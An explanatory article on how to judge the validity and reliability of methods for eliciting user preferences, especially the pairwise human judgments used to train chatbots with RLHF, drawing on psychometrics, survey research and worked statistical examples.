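# Validity and reliability of methods for eliciting user preferences

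## What it means to measure a preference

Preference elicitation means using people's answers or behaviour to find out what they want. Economists, psychologists and survey researchers have worked on it for decades. Developers of AI systems now depend on it too, because they train chatbots and other assistants on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. An elicitation method is any procedure that turns a person's answers or behaviour into a statement about what that person prefers. The target attitude is the preference or disposition that the method's designer wants to measure. How far to trust a method depends on its validity, roughly whether it measures the target attitude, and its reliability, roughly whether it would give the same result again.

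Suppose a chatbot shows a user two answers to each of ten questions, and the user picks the longer answer seven times. The user may like detail. Or the user may want correct answers but, unable to check them, take length as a sign of care, in which case padding would not help. The result could also be due to chance, since someone who chose by tossing a coin would pick the longer answer at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time. A developer should make the chatbot's answers longer in the first case and more accurate in the second, and should wait for more data before changing anything in the third.

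More data would rule out the coin-tosser, who has less than one chance in ten thousand of picking the longer answer 70 times in 100. It would not distinguish between the other two users, who make the same choices as each other however many comparisons they see.

Real preference data contain the same ambiguity. In the clinical cases of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the answers that won comparisons were systematically longer than those that lost, and preference scores were inversely related to safety-critical quality. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found chosen answers only slightly longer than rejected ones, so the size of the effect probably depends a good deal on the data. People may prefer longer answers because they mistake length for quality. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) gives this idea some support, since longer explanations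 made participants more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, but the experiment did not measure preference.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the possible explanations for a preference. The outputs were designed to differ in quality, but the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. Human judges picked the better output 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed which output was longer and collected 300 new judgments from 12 returning annotators. Even this reversal did not isolate a bias toward length, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a text to reach a word count may change its quality in other ways.

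### Elicitation methods and their use in AI systems

AI developers mostly use four kinds of elicitation method. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report on matching AI agents to their users' attitudes to risk, links such methods to the learning techniques that use them. The table largely follows that report.

| Method | What the person supplies | How an AI system can use it | A known difficulty |
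|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score for one output, say from 0 to 100 | Preference modelling: fit a function that predicts the scores | One person may score the same output differently on different days |
| Pairwise choice | The better of two outputs | Preference modelling: fit a function that predicts the choices | Judgments get harder as the two outputs get closer in quality |
| Self-description | A statement or instruction in words | Prompting: add the description to the system's instructions | The person may not know the attitude or may describe it badly |
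| Observed behaviour | A record of purchases, clicks or listening | Imitation learning: train the system to reproduce the behaviour | The record may leave out the options that the person turned down |

Pairwise choice suits tastes that people can recognise but cannot put into words. For example, most listeners can say which of two songs they like better, even though few can describe a song they would love.

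The methods also differ in the kind of preference they measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish stated preferences, which a user reports, from revealed preferences, which best explain what the user does, and deep preferences, which would best satisfy the user's values and commitments. These can differ within one person. A user might ask for short answers, click on long ones, and on reflection want whichever kind leaves fewer mistakes in the finished work. A method can therefore provide good evidence of one kind of preference and poor evidence of another, so its validity can be judged only for a specified kind.

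### From choices to scores

Pairwise choices matter most for chatbots because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure in which developers train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the statistics. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score *r* and makes the probability of choosing answer A over answer B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

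$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a developer can learn from choices only how answers' scores differ, not whether either answer was good.

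To apply the model, developers usually take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until the choices people made are as probable as possible. The result is a reward model. They then tune the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour.

When a user tends to pick longer answers, the fitted score doesn't show whether the user likes detail or mistakes length for quality. Suppose the score depends only on length, and the user picks the longer answer 70% of the time when it has 100 extra words. The fitted score then rises by about 0.85 per 100 words, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and the model predicts that the user will choose an answer with 300 extra words 93% of the time. These numbers are the same whichever explanation is true, so a chatbot tuned on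 the score will write longer answers in both cases. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models learned to score longer answers higher even when the added text did not make them more helpful.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF relies on assumptions about measurement that its users rarely examine. These are that each person has a preference about the answers, that the task captures this preference, and that combining many people's judgments recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions hold tolerably well when people share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer plausibly meet these conditions, but judgments about contested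 values meet them much less often. Some people answer questions about such values without holding any opinion, and survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

### Validity and reliability

Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a method valid if it measures what its users take it to measure, and not some other facet of people's behaviour or preferences. They consider it reliable if it gives consistent, reproducible results, which it cannot do if random noise affects them too much.

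Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a method's results as the target attitude, for a stated use. Reliability is the degree to which the results stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Random noise and systematic bias both come from something other than the target attitude, but noise varies unpredictably each time a user is asked, while bias recurs every time.

The formal treatment of reliability comes from classical test theory, part of psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. The theory splits every observed score into a true score and an error (Groh, 2025, *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*). The true score is the average a person would get over endless independent repetitions of the same measurement. In an example from Lane's *Measurement*, a person whose average response time is 345 scores 358 on one trial, so the error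 on that trial is 13. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. It ranges from 0, when all the variation in observed scores comes from error, to 1, when the scores contain no error.

A person's true score is their average over endless repetitions of a test, so it includes any error that leans the same way each time and may not describe the person accurately. A psychometrics textbook from the Personality Project gives the classic example of sorting young chicks by sex. A sorter who misjudges a male chick can only call it female, so the mistakes do not average out to zero. Similarly, the user who mistakes length for quality may have a high and steady true score on a test of "taste for detail" without having that taste.

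The modern idea of validity owes most to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955). They observed that some tests are fairly simple to validate. An employer who wants to predict job performance can correlate it with test scores, and a teacher can check that an exam samples the syllabus. But often no outcome or body of content adequately defines the quality being tested. The tester is then making a claim about a construct, an attribute that people are supposed to have and that their answers are supposed to reflect. Most preferences are constructs in this sense, since no single act would settle whether someone has a taste for detail.

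Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. So they add more invented findings: the scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations are strong evidence against the ambition interpretation. Together, the findings make the anxiety interpretation fairly safe, but they cannot prove it.

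They also objected to calling a test simply "valid" and wanted its degree of validity stated, ideally as the share of the variance in scores that the construct accounts for.

### A worked example: target, bias and noise

A small extension of classical test theory puts both ideas into one equation. A developer gives several hundred users the same set of comparisons and computes a "taste for detail" score *X* for each of them. Then

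$$X = T + B + E$$

where *T* is the target attitude (how much the user likes detail), *B* is systematic bias (how strongly the user takes length for quality) and *E* is random noise. Suppose that the three are uncorrelated, so that their variances across users add up, and that these variances are 4, 4 and 2. The numbers are only illustrative. The total variance is 10.

Both *T* and *B* come back when the same users answer again, so the reliability coefficient, the share of the variance that is repeatable, is (4 + 4)/10 = 0.8. Psychologists conventionally regard values above 0.8 as good. Yet the target attitude accounts for only 4/10 = 0.4 of the variance. The correlation between the scores and the target attitude is the square root of that share, about 0.63. (The covariance of *X* and *T* is 4, and dividing it by the two standard deviations, √10 and 2, gives 0.63.)

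Changing one variance at a time shows how loosely the two properties hang together:

| Variance of target | Variance of bias | Variance of noise | Reliability | Target's share of variance | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Reliability is 0.80 in the first row, which has a consistent bias, and 0.67 in the second, which has none, although the second row's scores follow the target attitude much more closely. The bias raises reliability because it adds variance that repeats. Groh proves that, for test-retest correlations in general, errors shared by two sittings raise the correlation, and the coefficient alone is not enough to distinguish them from real signal. *B* is a shared error of this kind. The reliability formula in *Analyzing Statistical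 Mediation with Multiple Informants*, which concerns people rated by different kinds of informant, likewise includes both trait variance and method variance in the numerator.

Removing all the noise, as in the third row, gives perfect reliability but raises the correlation with the target only from 0.63 to 0.71. A developer who responds to the length problem by collecting more comparisons per user can gain at most this improvement.

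The fourth row keeps the method but changes the users to a group with more uniform tastes, and all the figures fall. Lane treats reliability as a property of a test in a given population, not of the test alone. The same is true of validity in this model, so a figure obtained on paid annotators may not apply to a product's customers.

Reliability does put a ceiling on validity. Noise is uncorrelated with everything outside the sitting that produced it, so only the repeatable part of a score, *T* + *B*, can correlate with anything else. The correlation between *X* and that repeatable part is the square root of the reliability, here √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and the correlation with the target attitude cannot exceed it. The scores would reach the ceiling only if *B* did not vary at all. In general,

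$$\text{corr}(X,T) = \sqrt{\text{reliability}} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(B)}}$$

which here gives 0.89 × 0.71 = 0.63. A method with a reliability of 0.25 cannot correlate above 0.5 with any attitude, whatever its other merits. Poor reliability is therefore enough to reject a method for many purposes, while good reliability only keeps it in the running.

Survey researchers have estimated this decomposition for real questions. Pirralha and Weber (2020), in *Correction for measurement error in invariance testing*, use a question about whether immigration is bad or good for the country's economy, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. For the United Kingdom, they take coefficients of 0.782 for the attitude and 0.383 for the reaction to the method from a prediction tool built on thousands of earlier survey questions. Squaring them attributes about 61% of the variance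 to the attitude and 15% to the method, which leaves 24% for noise, so reliability is about 0.76. (In this literature, "validity" means only the attitude's share of the repeatable part, about 0.81 here, and "quality" means the product of validity and reliability.) The method term covers such things as reactions to the response scale or to an interviewer. If a respondent consistently misread the question, the effect would probably still count toward the 61%.

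The model describes only variance, so it doesn't capture bias that is the same for everyone. If every user overrates long answers by the same amount, the ranking of users by taste for detail and all the correlations stay the same, but a chatbot that sets its answer length from the average score will still write too much. Bias may well also be correlated with the target, for example if people who like detail also tend to trust length. The variances then no longer simply add. With a correlation of 0.5 between *T* and *B*, the first row's scores would correlate 0.80 with the target instead of 0.63.

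### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe *T* directly, so in practice researchers would not know the 0.4 in the example and would have to set bounds on it using correlations with other measures. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of its reliable variance is irrelevant. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. That share then seems to lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range that further studies can narrow.

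Consistency checks go only part of the way. They do expose some bad data: Ghafouri and colleagues found one annotator who rated an identical exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But they also point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can look highly reliable while measuring something the designer did not intend. A full assessment therefore combines several kinds of evidence:

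- Content and comprehension: the designer states the target attitude, and users turn out to understand the question in that sense.
- Repetition: the same users give the same answers when nothing relevant has changed.
- Precision: the remaining noise is small enough for the decision at hand.
- Convergent and discriminant evidence: different methods agree about one attitude, and measures of distinct attitudes correlate only weakly.
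- Controlled changes: answers shift when something relevant to the attitude changes, and stay put when only wording, order or padding does.
- Criteria: results match outcomes outside the method, such as real choices and what users later endorse.

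## Stating what the method should measure and checking that users understand the question

A developer has to decide what the scores should show before collecting any of this evidence. "The ratings measure what users prefer" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies whose attitude the method measures, what the attitude is toward, whether it is momentary or lasting, and how the developer will use the result. For the chatbot that shows users a short and a long answer, the claim might be: "When a paying customer chooses between two answers they know are correct, the choice shows how much detail they will want over the next three months. We will use these choices to set the length of that customer's answers."

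The wording of a claim determines which evidence counts. If the claim is about what customers prefer over three months, results from hired annotators are not enough. If a customer picks the long answer today and the short one next week, at least one of those choices is an error, because the preference is supposed to hold for all three months. But developers of a music app who want to know what a listener feels like hearing now should expect the answer to change.

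A questionnaire can easily measure attitudes toward the wrong thing. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a meal at a popular restaurant more than twice as highly as one at a mediocre restaurant. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular restaurant. Nate takes the chance and Kate goes to the mediocre restaurant. A questionnaire about the restaurants would give the same result for both, because they differ only in their attitude to risk.

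The intended use determines how accurate the method has to be. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two roles for an AI agent. It can be a proxy, which represents the user and should copy the user's attitude to risk, or an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude to risk the developer sets or tightly limits to get good outcomes. A proxy requires a fairly exact measurement of each user's attitude to risk, whereas a tool with three settings requires only enough information to pick one of them.

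### Stated, revealed and deep preferences

The claim also has to specify the kind of preference. For example, the user who asks for short answers but clicks on long ones might write "keep answers short" in a profile, then compare a short and a long answer on each of 20 tasks and pick the long one 14 times. After finishing each task, the user says which answer would have been better, naming the long one on 8 of the 14 tasks where they had picked it and on 1 of the other 6. This example assumes that these later judgments match the user's deep preferences.

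The developer could follow the profile, and always give short answers, or follow the choices. The number of errors in 20 tasks depends on the target:

| Target | Errors when following the profile | Errors when following the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | 0 | 14 |
| Revealed preference | 14 | 0 |
| Deep preference | 9 | 7 |

Each method is perfect by one standard and wrong on most tasks by another. Against deep preferences they hardly differ. (The middle row simplifies a little. A revealed preference is whatever best explains the whole pattern of choices, so a slip of the finger would still be an error.)

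Behaviour depends on people's circumstances, though developers sometimes treat it as the most trustworthy of the three because it doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, calls this the inversion problem and writes it as P(B | M, C) ≠ P(B | M), where B is behaviour, M is the person's mental state and C is the context. In the slides' example, a senior professor with little teaching writes 800 words per review of conference papers, and a postdoc who works 60-hour weeks and reviews at midnight writes 400. The professor looks more thorough, but the postdoc may just have less time.

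The slides recommend respecting people's preferences by default. They allow exceptions when a preference severely harms other people, when it formed under poor conditions such as fatigue or manipulation, or when it would cause collective harm if many people acted on it. Only poor conditions create a measurement problem, since a tired person's choice may not reflect what that person wants. Harm to others can be a reason not to act on a preference even when a method measures it accurately.

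### Two views of what makes a method valid

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the inferences and actions that people base on test scores, not to the test itself. On this view, validity depends on the evidence for an interpretation and a use of the scores. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, take the same approach. Their 2014 edition names five sources of evidence: test content, the processes by which people respond, the relations among test items, the relations between scores and other variables, and the consequences of using the test.

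Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned this into a working procedure. The tester writes out the chain of inferences that leads from an answer to a decision, then looks for the weakest one. The chatbot's developer makes four inferences: a click records the choice the customer meant to make, the ten comparisons represent the many others the developer could have shown, choices in the test match what the customer wants in ordinary work, and longer answers would serve the customer better. If the third inference fails, more comparisons of the same type will not fix the argument.

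Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a simpler and stricter definition in 2004. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. They treat evidence as a way to find out whether a test is valid, not as part of validity itself.

If people on phones chose short answers much more often than people on laptops, the type of device would predict choices, and a developer might reasonably use it to set answer length. But it would not measure taste for detail, because a change in someone's taste does not change the device they are holding. Kane could agree, since nothing supports interpreting the device as a taste. The two views differ when no settled attitude lies behind the answers. Kane's approach lets the developer make a more modest claim instead, such as "customers who see answers in this layout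 usually choose the longer one", and collect evidence for that. For Borsboom, the method would have failed to measure an attitude, however useful the modest claim was.

Kane's approach is probably more useful for choosing a method because it shows what to test. But any claim about an attitude assumes that Borsboom's condition holds, which is doubtful for many of the questions AI developers ask.

### Is there an attitude to measure?

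The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for doubting that survey answers reflect fixed opinions in 1964. He used a panel study in which interviewers asked the same American adults the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had guessed. If everyone either held a fixed opinion or guessed, about 30% would have held one, since 30% + 70%/2 = 65%.

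Converse also found that answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 as well as answers from 1958 did. If opinions had changed gradually, the older answers would have been less informative. He therefore proposed that some people held perfectly stable opinions and the rest answered at random. In that case, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been answering at random, and their 1958 answers should be unrelated to their 1960 answers. Those who didn't switch would include both people with stable opinions and people who had given the same answer twice by chance. For a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, Converse predicted correlations of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the others, and found 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted his other questions less well. He concluded, in a passage that Zaller and Feldman (1992) quote, that "large portions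 of an electorate" lack meaningful beliefs even about issues that political elites dispute intensely.

People who had spoken unprompted about an issue gave much more stable answers to questions about it. The same questions were adequately reliable for them but nearly useless for others, so a developer can't assume that customers have opinions on a topic just because experts do.

Critics blamed the questions for the inconsistent answers. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, modelled the vagueness of the questions and response categories and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to it. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) reanalysed the same panel and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, arguing in part that people can have an attitude and still vary their answers.

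In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% changed their answer. Vague wording doesn't seem to be the main cause, since improving four questions from a major election survey didn't significantly change the rate. Jenke and King also doubt that so many people lack opinions, because other researchers have replicated many findings from opinion surveys. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people choose.

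PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* describes one of their experiments, in which participants were told that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better one for them and the country. Participants then chose between A and B in four elections. Anyone trying to be right as often as possible should choose A every time, but an average of 45% of participants did not. Some of them may have varied their choices deliberately rather than at random, wrongly believing that they should choose A in three elections out of four.

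Asking people how sure they are doesn't reliably show whether they hold a stable belief. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, found substantial instability over time even among people who said they were 100% certain of false claims about topics such as climate change and vaccine side effects.

### Constructed preferences and four types of response

An answer may also fall between a settled opinion and a guess. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people may construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The best-known evidence comes from preference reversals, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in 1971. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. A common explanation is that people focus on the size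 of the prizes when naming a price and give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing. Both answers reflect something people care about, but they cannot both come from a single ranking of the two bets.

This account predicts that answers will be steadier if people have the same considerations in mind each time. Jenke and King tried to arrange this by showing some participants the same content both times before asking a question. According to PPC Land, none of five such primes had much effect on instability. This is evidence against the preceding question being the main cause of changed answers, though people could still think of different things each time for other reasons.

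Ghafouri and colleagues sort the responses in AI training data into four types and propose a different treatment for each:

| Response type | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers to complete the task | Extreme variation on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
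| Constructed preference | A preference assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers to equivalent questions | Improve the elicitation method; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | Illogical answers, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the method or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | Stability over time and across wordings; links to behaviour and related attitudes | Train on it, and represent disagreement instead of averaging it away |

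Deleting every inconsistent answer would throw away information about constructed preferences. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same non-committal chatbot answer about Kanye West as a role model, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. A developer could learn more by asking separately about balance and directness.

However, the sorting takes a lot of judgment. To separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified every inconsistent rating of a generic exchange, such as a greeting, as a non-attitude, and treat this pattern as support for their scheme. But the type of content was one of the factors they used to classify the ratings, so the scheme itself partly produced the pattern. They acknowledge that a non-attitude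 and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical answers.

### When a variable answer is a weak preference

A user who picks answer A over answer B three times out of four may prefer A only slightly. Random utility models represent this by giving each option a stable value to the person plus a random component that changes from one occasion to the next. The person picks the option with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, converts a 75% choice rate into a score difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for many constructed preferences.

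It also weakens Converse's argument. Suppose nobody guesses, and everyone leans toward one side and chooses it with a probability of 0.774 each time. Two answers from the same person then agree 0.774² + 0.226² ≈ 65% of the time, the same rate as if 30% of people had fixed opinions and 70% guessed. People who switch sides have given one answer on each side, and if the probability stays constant, the order of those answers doesn't help predict the next one, just as it wouldn't if they were guessing. The near-zero correlation that Converse found is therefore evidence against gradual changes of opinion, but it doesn't show that the switchers were guessing.

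More repetitions would distinguish the two cases. The table gives the share of people who would choose the same side every time:

| Times asked | 30% have fixed opinions, 70% guess | Everyone leans 77 to 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| 10 | 30.1% | 7.7% |

The cases are identical when people answer the question two or three times, and still hard to tell apart when they answer it four times. Asking ten times would separate the cases easily, provided that people didn't remember and repeat their earlier answers.

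People who are evenly torn between two options are a harder case, because their answers also look random. Converse thought it absurd to suppose that so many people were perfectly torn, but he described how to distinguish them from people without an opinion. If the question became easier to agree with, torn people would shift toward agreement, whereas people without an opinion would keep guessing. A chatbot developer could similarly make one of the two answers plainly better. A user who then chooses it more often must have had some basis for choosing.

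Ghafouri and colleagues object that random utility models don't distinguish weak preferences from choices that follow an irrelevant feature. Suppose one user weakly prefers A and picks it 75% of the time, whether it appears on the left or the right. A second user always picks A when it appears on the left and chooses at random when it appears on the right. If each position is equally common, the second user also picks A 75% of the time, so the model assigns both users the same utility difference of 1.10. The developer has to compare each user's choice rates for the two positions to see that only the second user is responding to the layout.

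Guesses distort the results even when they are random. If 30% of answers come from people who choose A nine times in ten, and the rest are guesses, A wins 62% of comparisons. The fitted score difference is 0.49, compared with 2.20 for the people who have a preference. A still comes out ahead, but a developer would mistake a minority's strong preference for a weak preference shared by everyone.

### Checking the questions

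Even users with firm opinions can give misleading answers to a badly designed set of questions. The questions may leave out part of the attitude, or they may also measure something unrelated to it, two problems that Messick distinguished. Content validity is the degree to which the questions cover the attitude's parts, or facets, and nothing else.

A taste for detail might include wanting background, worked steps, examples and warnings. If every long answer in the test adds only examples, the results don't show whether users want warnings. To avoid such gaps, a designer can draw a grid with the facets of the preference as rows and the kinds of task as columns, then check that every important cell contains some comparisons. A grid can also show when two features always occur together. In the original JudgmentBench comparisons, the cell for better but shorter outputs would have been almost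 empty.

People who did not write the questions can then judge whether each one belongs. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple index for this in 1975. If *n* of *N* judges consider a question essential, its content validity ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 0.8 when nine of ten judges consider the question essential and 0 when five do. It measures only the judges' agreement, and experts may overlook the same possible misreadings by ordinary users that the designer overlooked.

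Researchers have to ask users how they understand a question. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) report in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?* that survey researchers usually follow rules of good writing, such as keeping questions simple and concrete, and that few test their questions before using them. The most respected test is cognitive debriefing, a detailed conversation with the respondent after a question, but researchers rarely do it because it takes so long.

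A closely related technique is the cognitive interview, in which users often think aloud while they answer. According to QRCA Views, a magazine for qualitative researchers, the aim is to find out what goes on in people's minds when they answer and, if this differs from what the researchers expected, why. For the chatbot, an interviewer might ask a user to put the question in their own words, explain what made the chosen answer better, and describe what would have changed their choice. A user who says "this one looks as though more work went into it" is probably taking length as a sign of quality.

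A few interviews can reveal a common misreading but may well miss a rare one. If 20% of users misread a question, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten randomly chosen interviewees will all read it correctly. If 5% misread it, the chance is about 60%. So interviews are better for finding out how users misread a question than for estimating how many do. Thinking aloud during an interview may change how people answer, and people can't report influences they don't notice.

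### When groups read the same word differently

Some people read "helpful" as "informative", but Ghafouri and colleagues note that others may read it as "emotionally supportive". The share of people who read it each way may differ between groups.

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two answers to a question about a problem at work users would rather receive. Answer A is more informative and answer B is more supportive. The developer asks 100 users in each of two countries to compare them. In both countries, 60 users would rather receive A and 40 would prefer B, but the interface asks which answer is more helpful. Everyone in the first country reads this as "more informative" and picks A, and everyone in the second reads it as "more supportive" and picks B. When the developer repeats the question a week later, all 200 users make the same choice, so test-retest agreement is 100%.

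The pooled data contain 100 choices for each answer, so a reward model would score the two equally, although 60% of users actually prefer A, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. Personalising by country would give A to the first country and B to the second. As a result, 100 users, 40 in the first country and 60 in the second, would receive the answer they wanted less, compared with 80 if everyone received A. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, personalisation may be appropriate when people's values differ, but when only their interpretations differ, the developer should fix the question.

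Psychometricians test for this by looking for differential item functioning. A question, or item, functions differently if people from two groups who have the same attitude tend to answer it differently. The developer first needs another measure of the attitude on which to match users, such as a set of comparisons that ask "Which answer would you rather receive?" Then the developer can fit a logistic regression:

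$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 MG$$

Here *P* is the probability that a user calls A more helpful, *M* is the user's score on the matching questions, and *G* is 0 for the first country and 1 for the second. If the item works the same way in both countries, β₂ and β₃ are both zero. If only β₂ is nonzero, the groups differ by the same amount, in log-odds, at every level of the attitude, whereas a nonzero β₃ means that the difference depends on the level.

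Readings will rarely divide so completely by country. Suppose 80% of users in the first country and 30% in the second read "helpful" as "informative", regardless of their preferences. Users with the same matching score will then call A more helpful 80% of the time in the first country and 30% in the second. That makes β₂ equal to ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ −2.23, which is large enough for a modest sample to detect.

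The test works only if the developer compares the right groups. If half the users in each country read the word one way and half read it the other way, β₂ is zero even though users still understand the question differently. The matching questions must also mean the same thing to each group. If they all contain the word "helpful", the different readings will shift the matching scores along with the answers to the item, and users with equal scores will no longer have equal attitudes.

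For ratings, researchers ask the same thing about a whole scale and call the property measurement invariance. A simple model for a rating *x* in group *g* is

$$x = \tau_g + \lambda_g T + E$$

where *T* is the target attitude, *E* is noise, λ shows how strongly ratings respond to the attitude, and τ is the starting level. If λ is equal across groups, a given difference in attitude moves the ratings by the same amount in each. Comparing the groups' averages also requires equal τ. Suppose the average attitude is 50 in both countries and λ is 1, but users in the second country add 10 points to every rating out of politeness. The averages will be 50 and 60, and the developer will see a difference in attitude that doesn't exist.

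The misreading of "helpful" is a more basic failure, because the ratings in the two countries reflect different attributes. A developer could detect it by also asking users to rate how informative and how supportive each answer is. Helpfulness ratings would track informativeness in one country and supportiveness in the other. The developer can fix this by replacing "helpful" with words closer to the target, such as "Which answer would you rather receive?", and then interviewing users about the new wording. Some may still take the question to be about which answer they would enjoy reading, and others about which would solve their problem.

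## Asking the same users the same questions again

Users who understand a question may still answer it differently on another day. Researchers usually check for this with a test-retest study, in which the same people answer the same questions at least twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that most surveys collecting preferences for AI systems ask each participant their questions only once, so the researchers can't know whether the answers would have been different in another session.

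### Designing the study

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In Study Two, the larger of their two experiments, the patients could differ in five ways, such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Each session contained 60 choices, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, so someone who completed all ten judged each of these pairs 20 times. The other 48 choices were 46 random pairs and two attention checks, in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life.

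The researchers expected almost everyone to agree on three of the six repeated pairs and expected disagreement on the other three. A developer should repeat both kinds, because clear comparisons show whether people are paying attention and close ones show how noisy the difficult judgments are. An average over all the repeats depends on the mix, so it is better to report the two groups separately. If the developer also wants one overall figure, the repeats should be a random sample of the comparisons the product will use.

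The gap between rounds should be long enough for people to forget their answers and short enough for the attitude to stay the same. If the claim is about how much detail a customer will want over the next three months, a gap of one or two weeks is reasonable. If it is about what a listener feels like hearing now, even an hour may be too long, and the developer may have to repeat the question within one session, with other questions in between. Very long gaps make changed answers hard to interpret. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returned to 530 contributors to the PRISM dataset after about two years. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, so a changed answer could easily have reflected new experience.

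People who see their earlier answers may repeat them to be consistent. The PRISM-X researchers showed participants the description of good AI behaviour that they had written in 2023 and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. In response, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that it did, although 46.8% edited the text when given the chance. This is good evidence that people still endorsed what they had written, but not that they would have written it again. In a test-retest study, the developer should hide earlier answers, change the order of the questions and mix the repeats with new material. Boerstler and colleagues also swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features. For ratings, hiding the number may help. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

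Swapping the positions of the two answers also exposes users who click without reading. A user who always picks the left-hand answer will choose the same answer 100% of the time if the layout stays the same and 0% of the time if the answers are swapped. But swapping also makes a mild habit of favouring one side look like random noise. Keeping the original layout for half the repeats lets the developer distinguish this habit from noise.

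The number of users depends on how precise the result has to be. If *A* is the expected agreement, *n* the total number of repeated questions, *m* the number per user and ρ the correlation between one user's repeats, the standard error of the measured agreement is about

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

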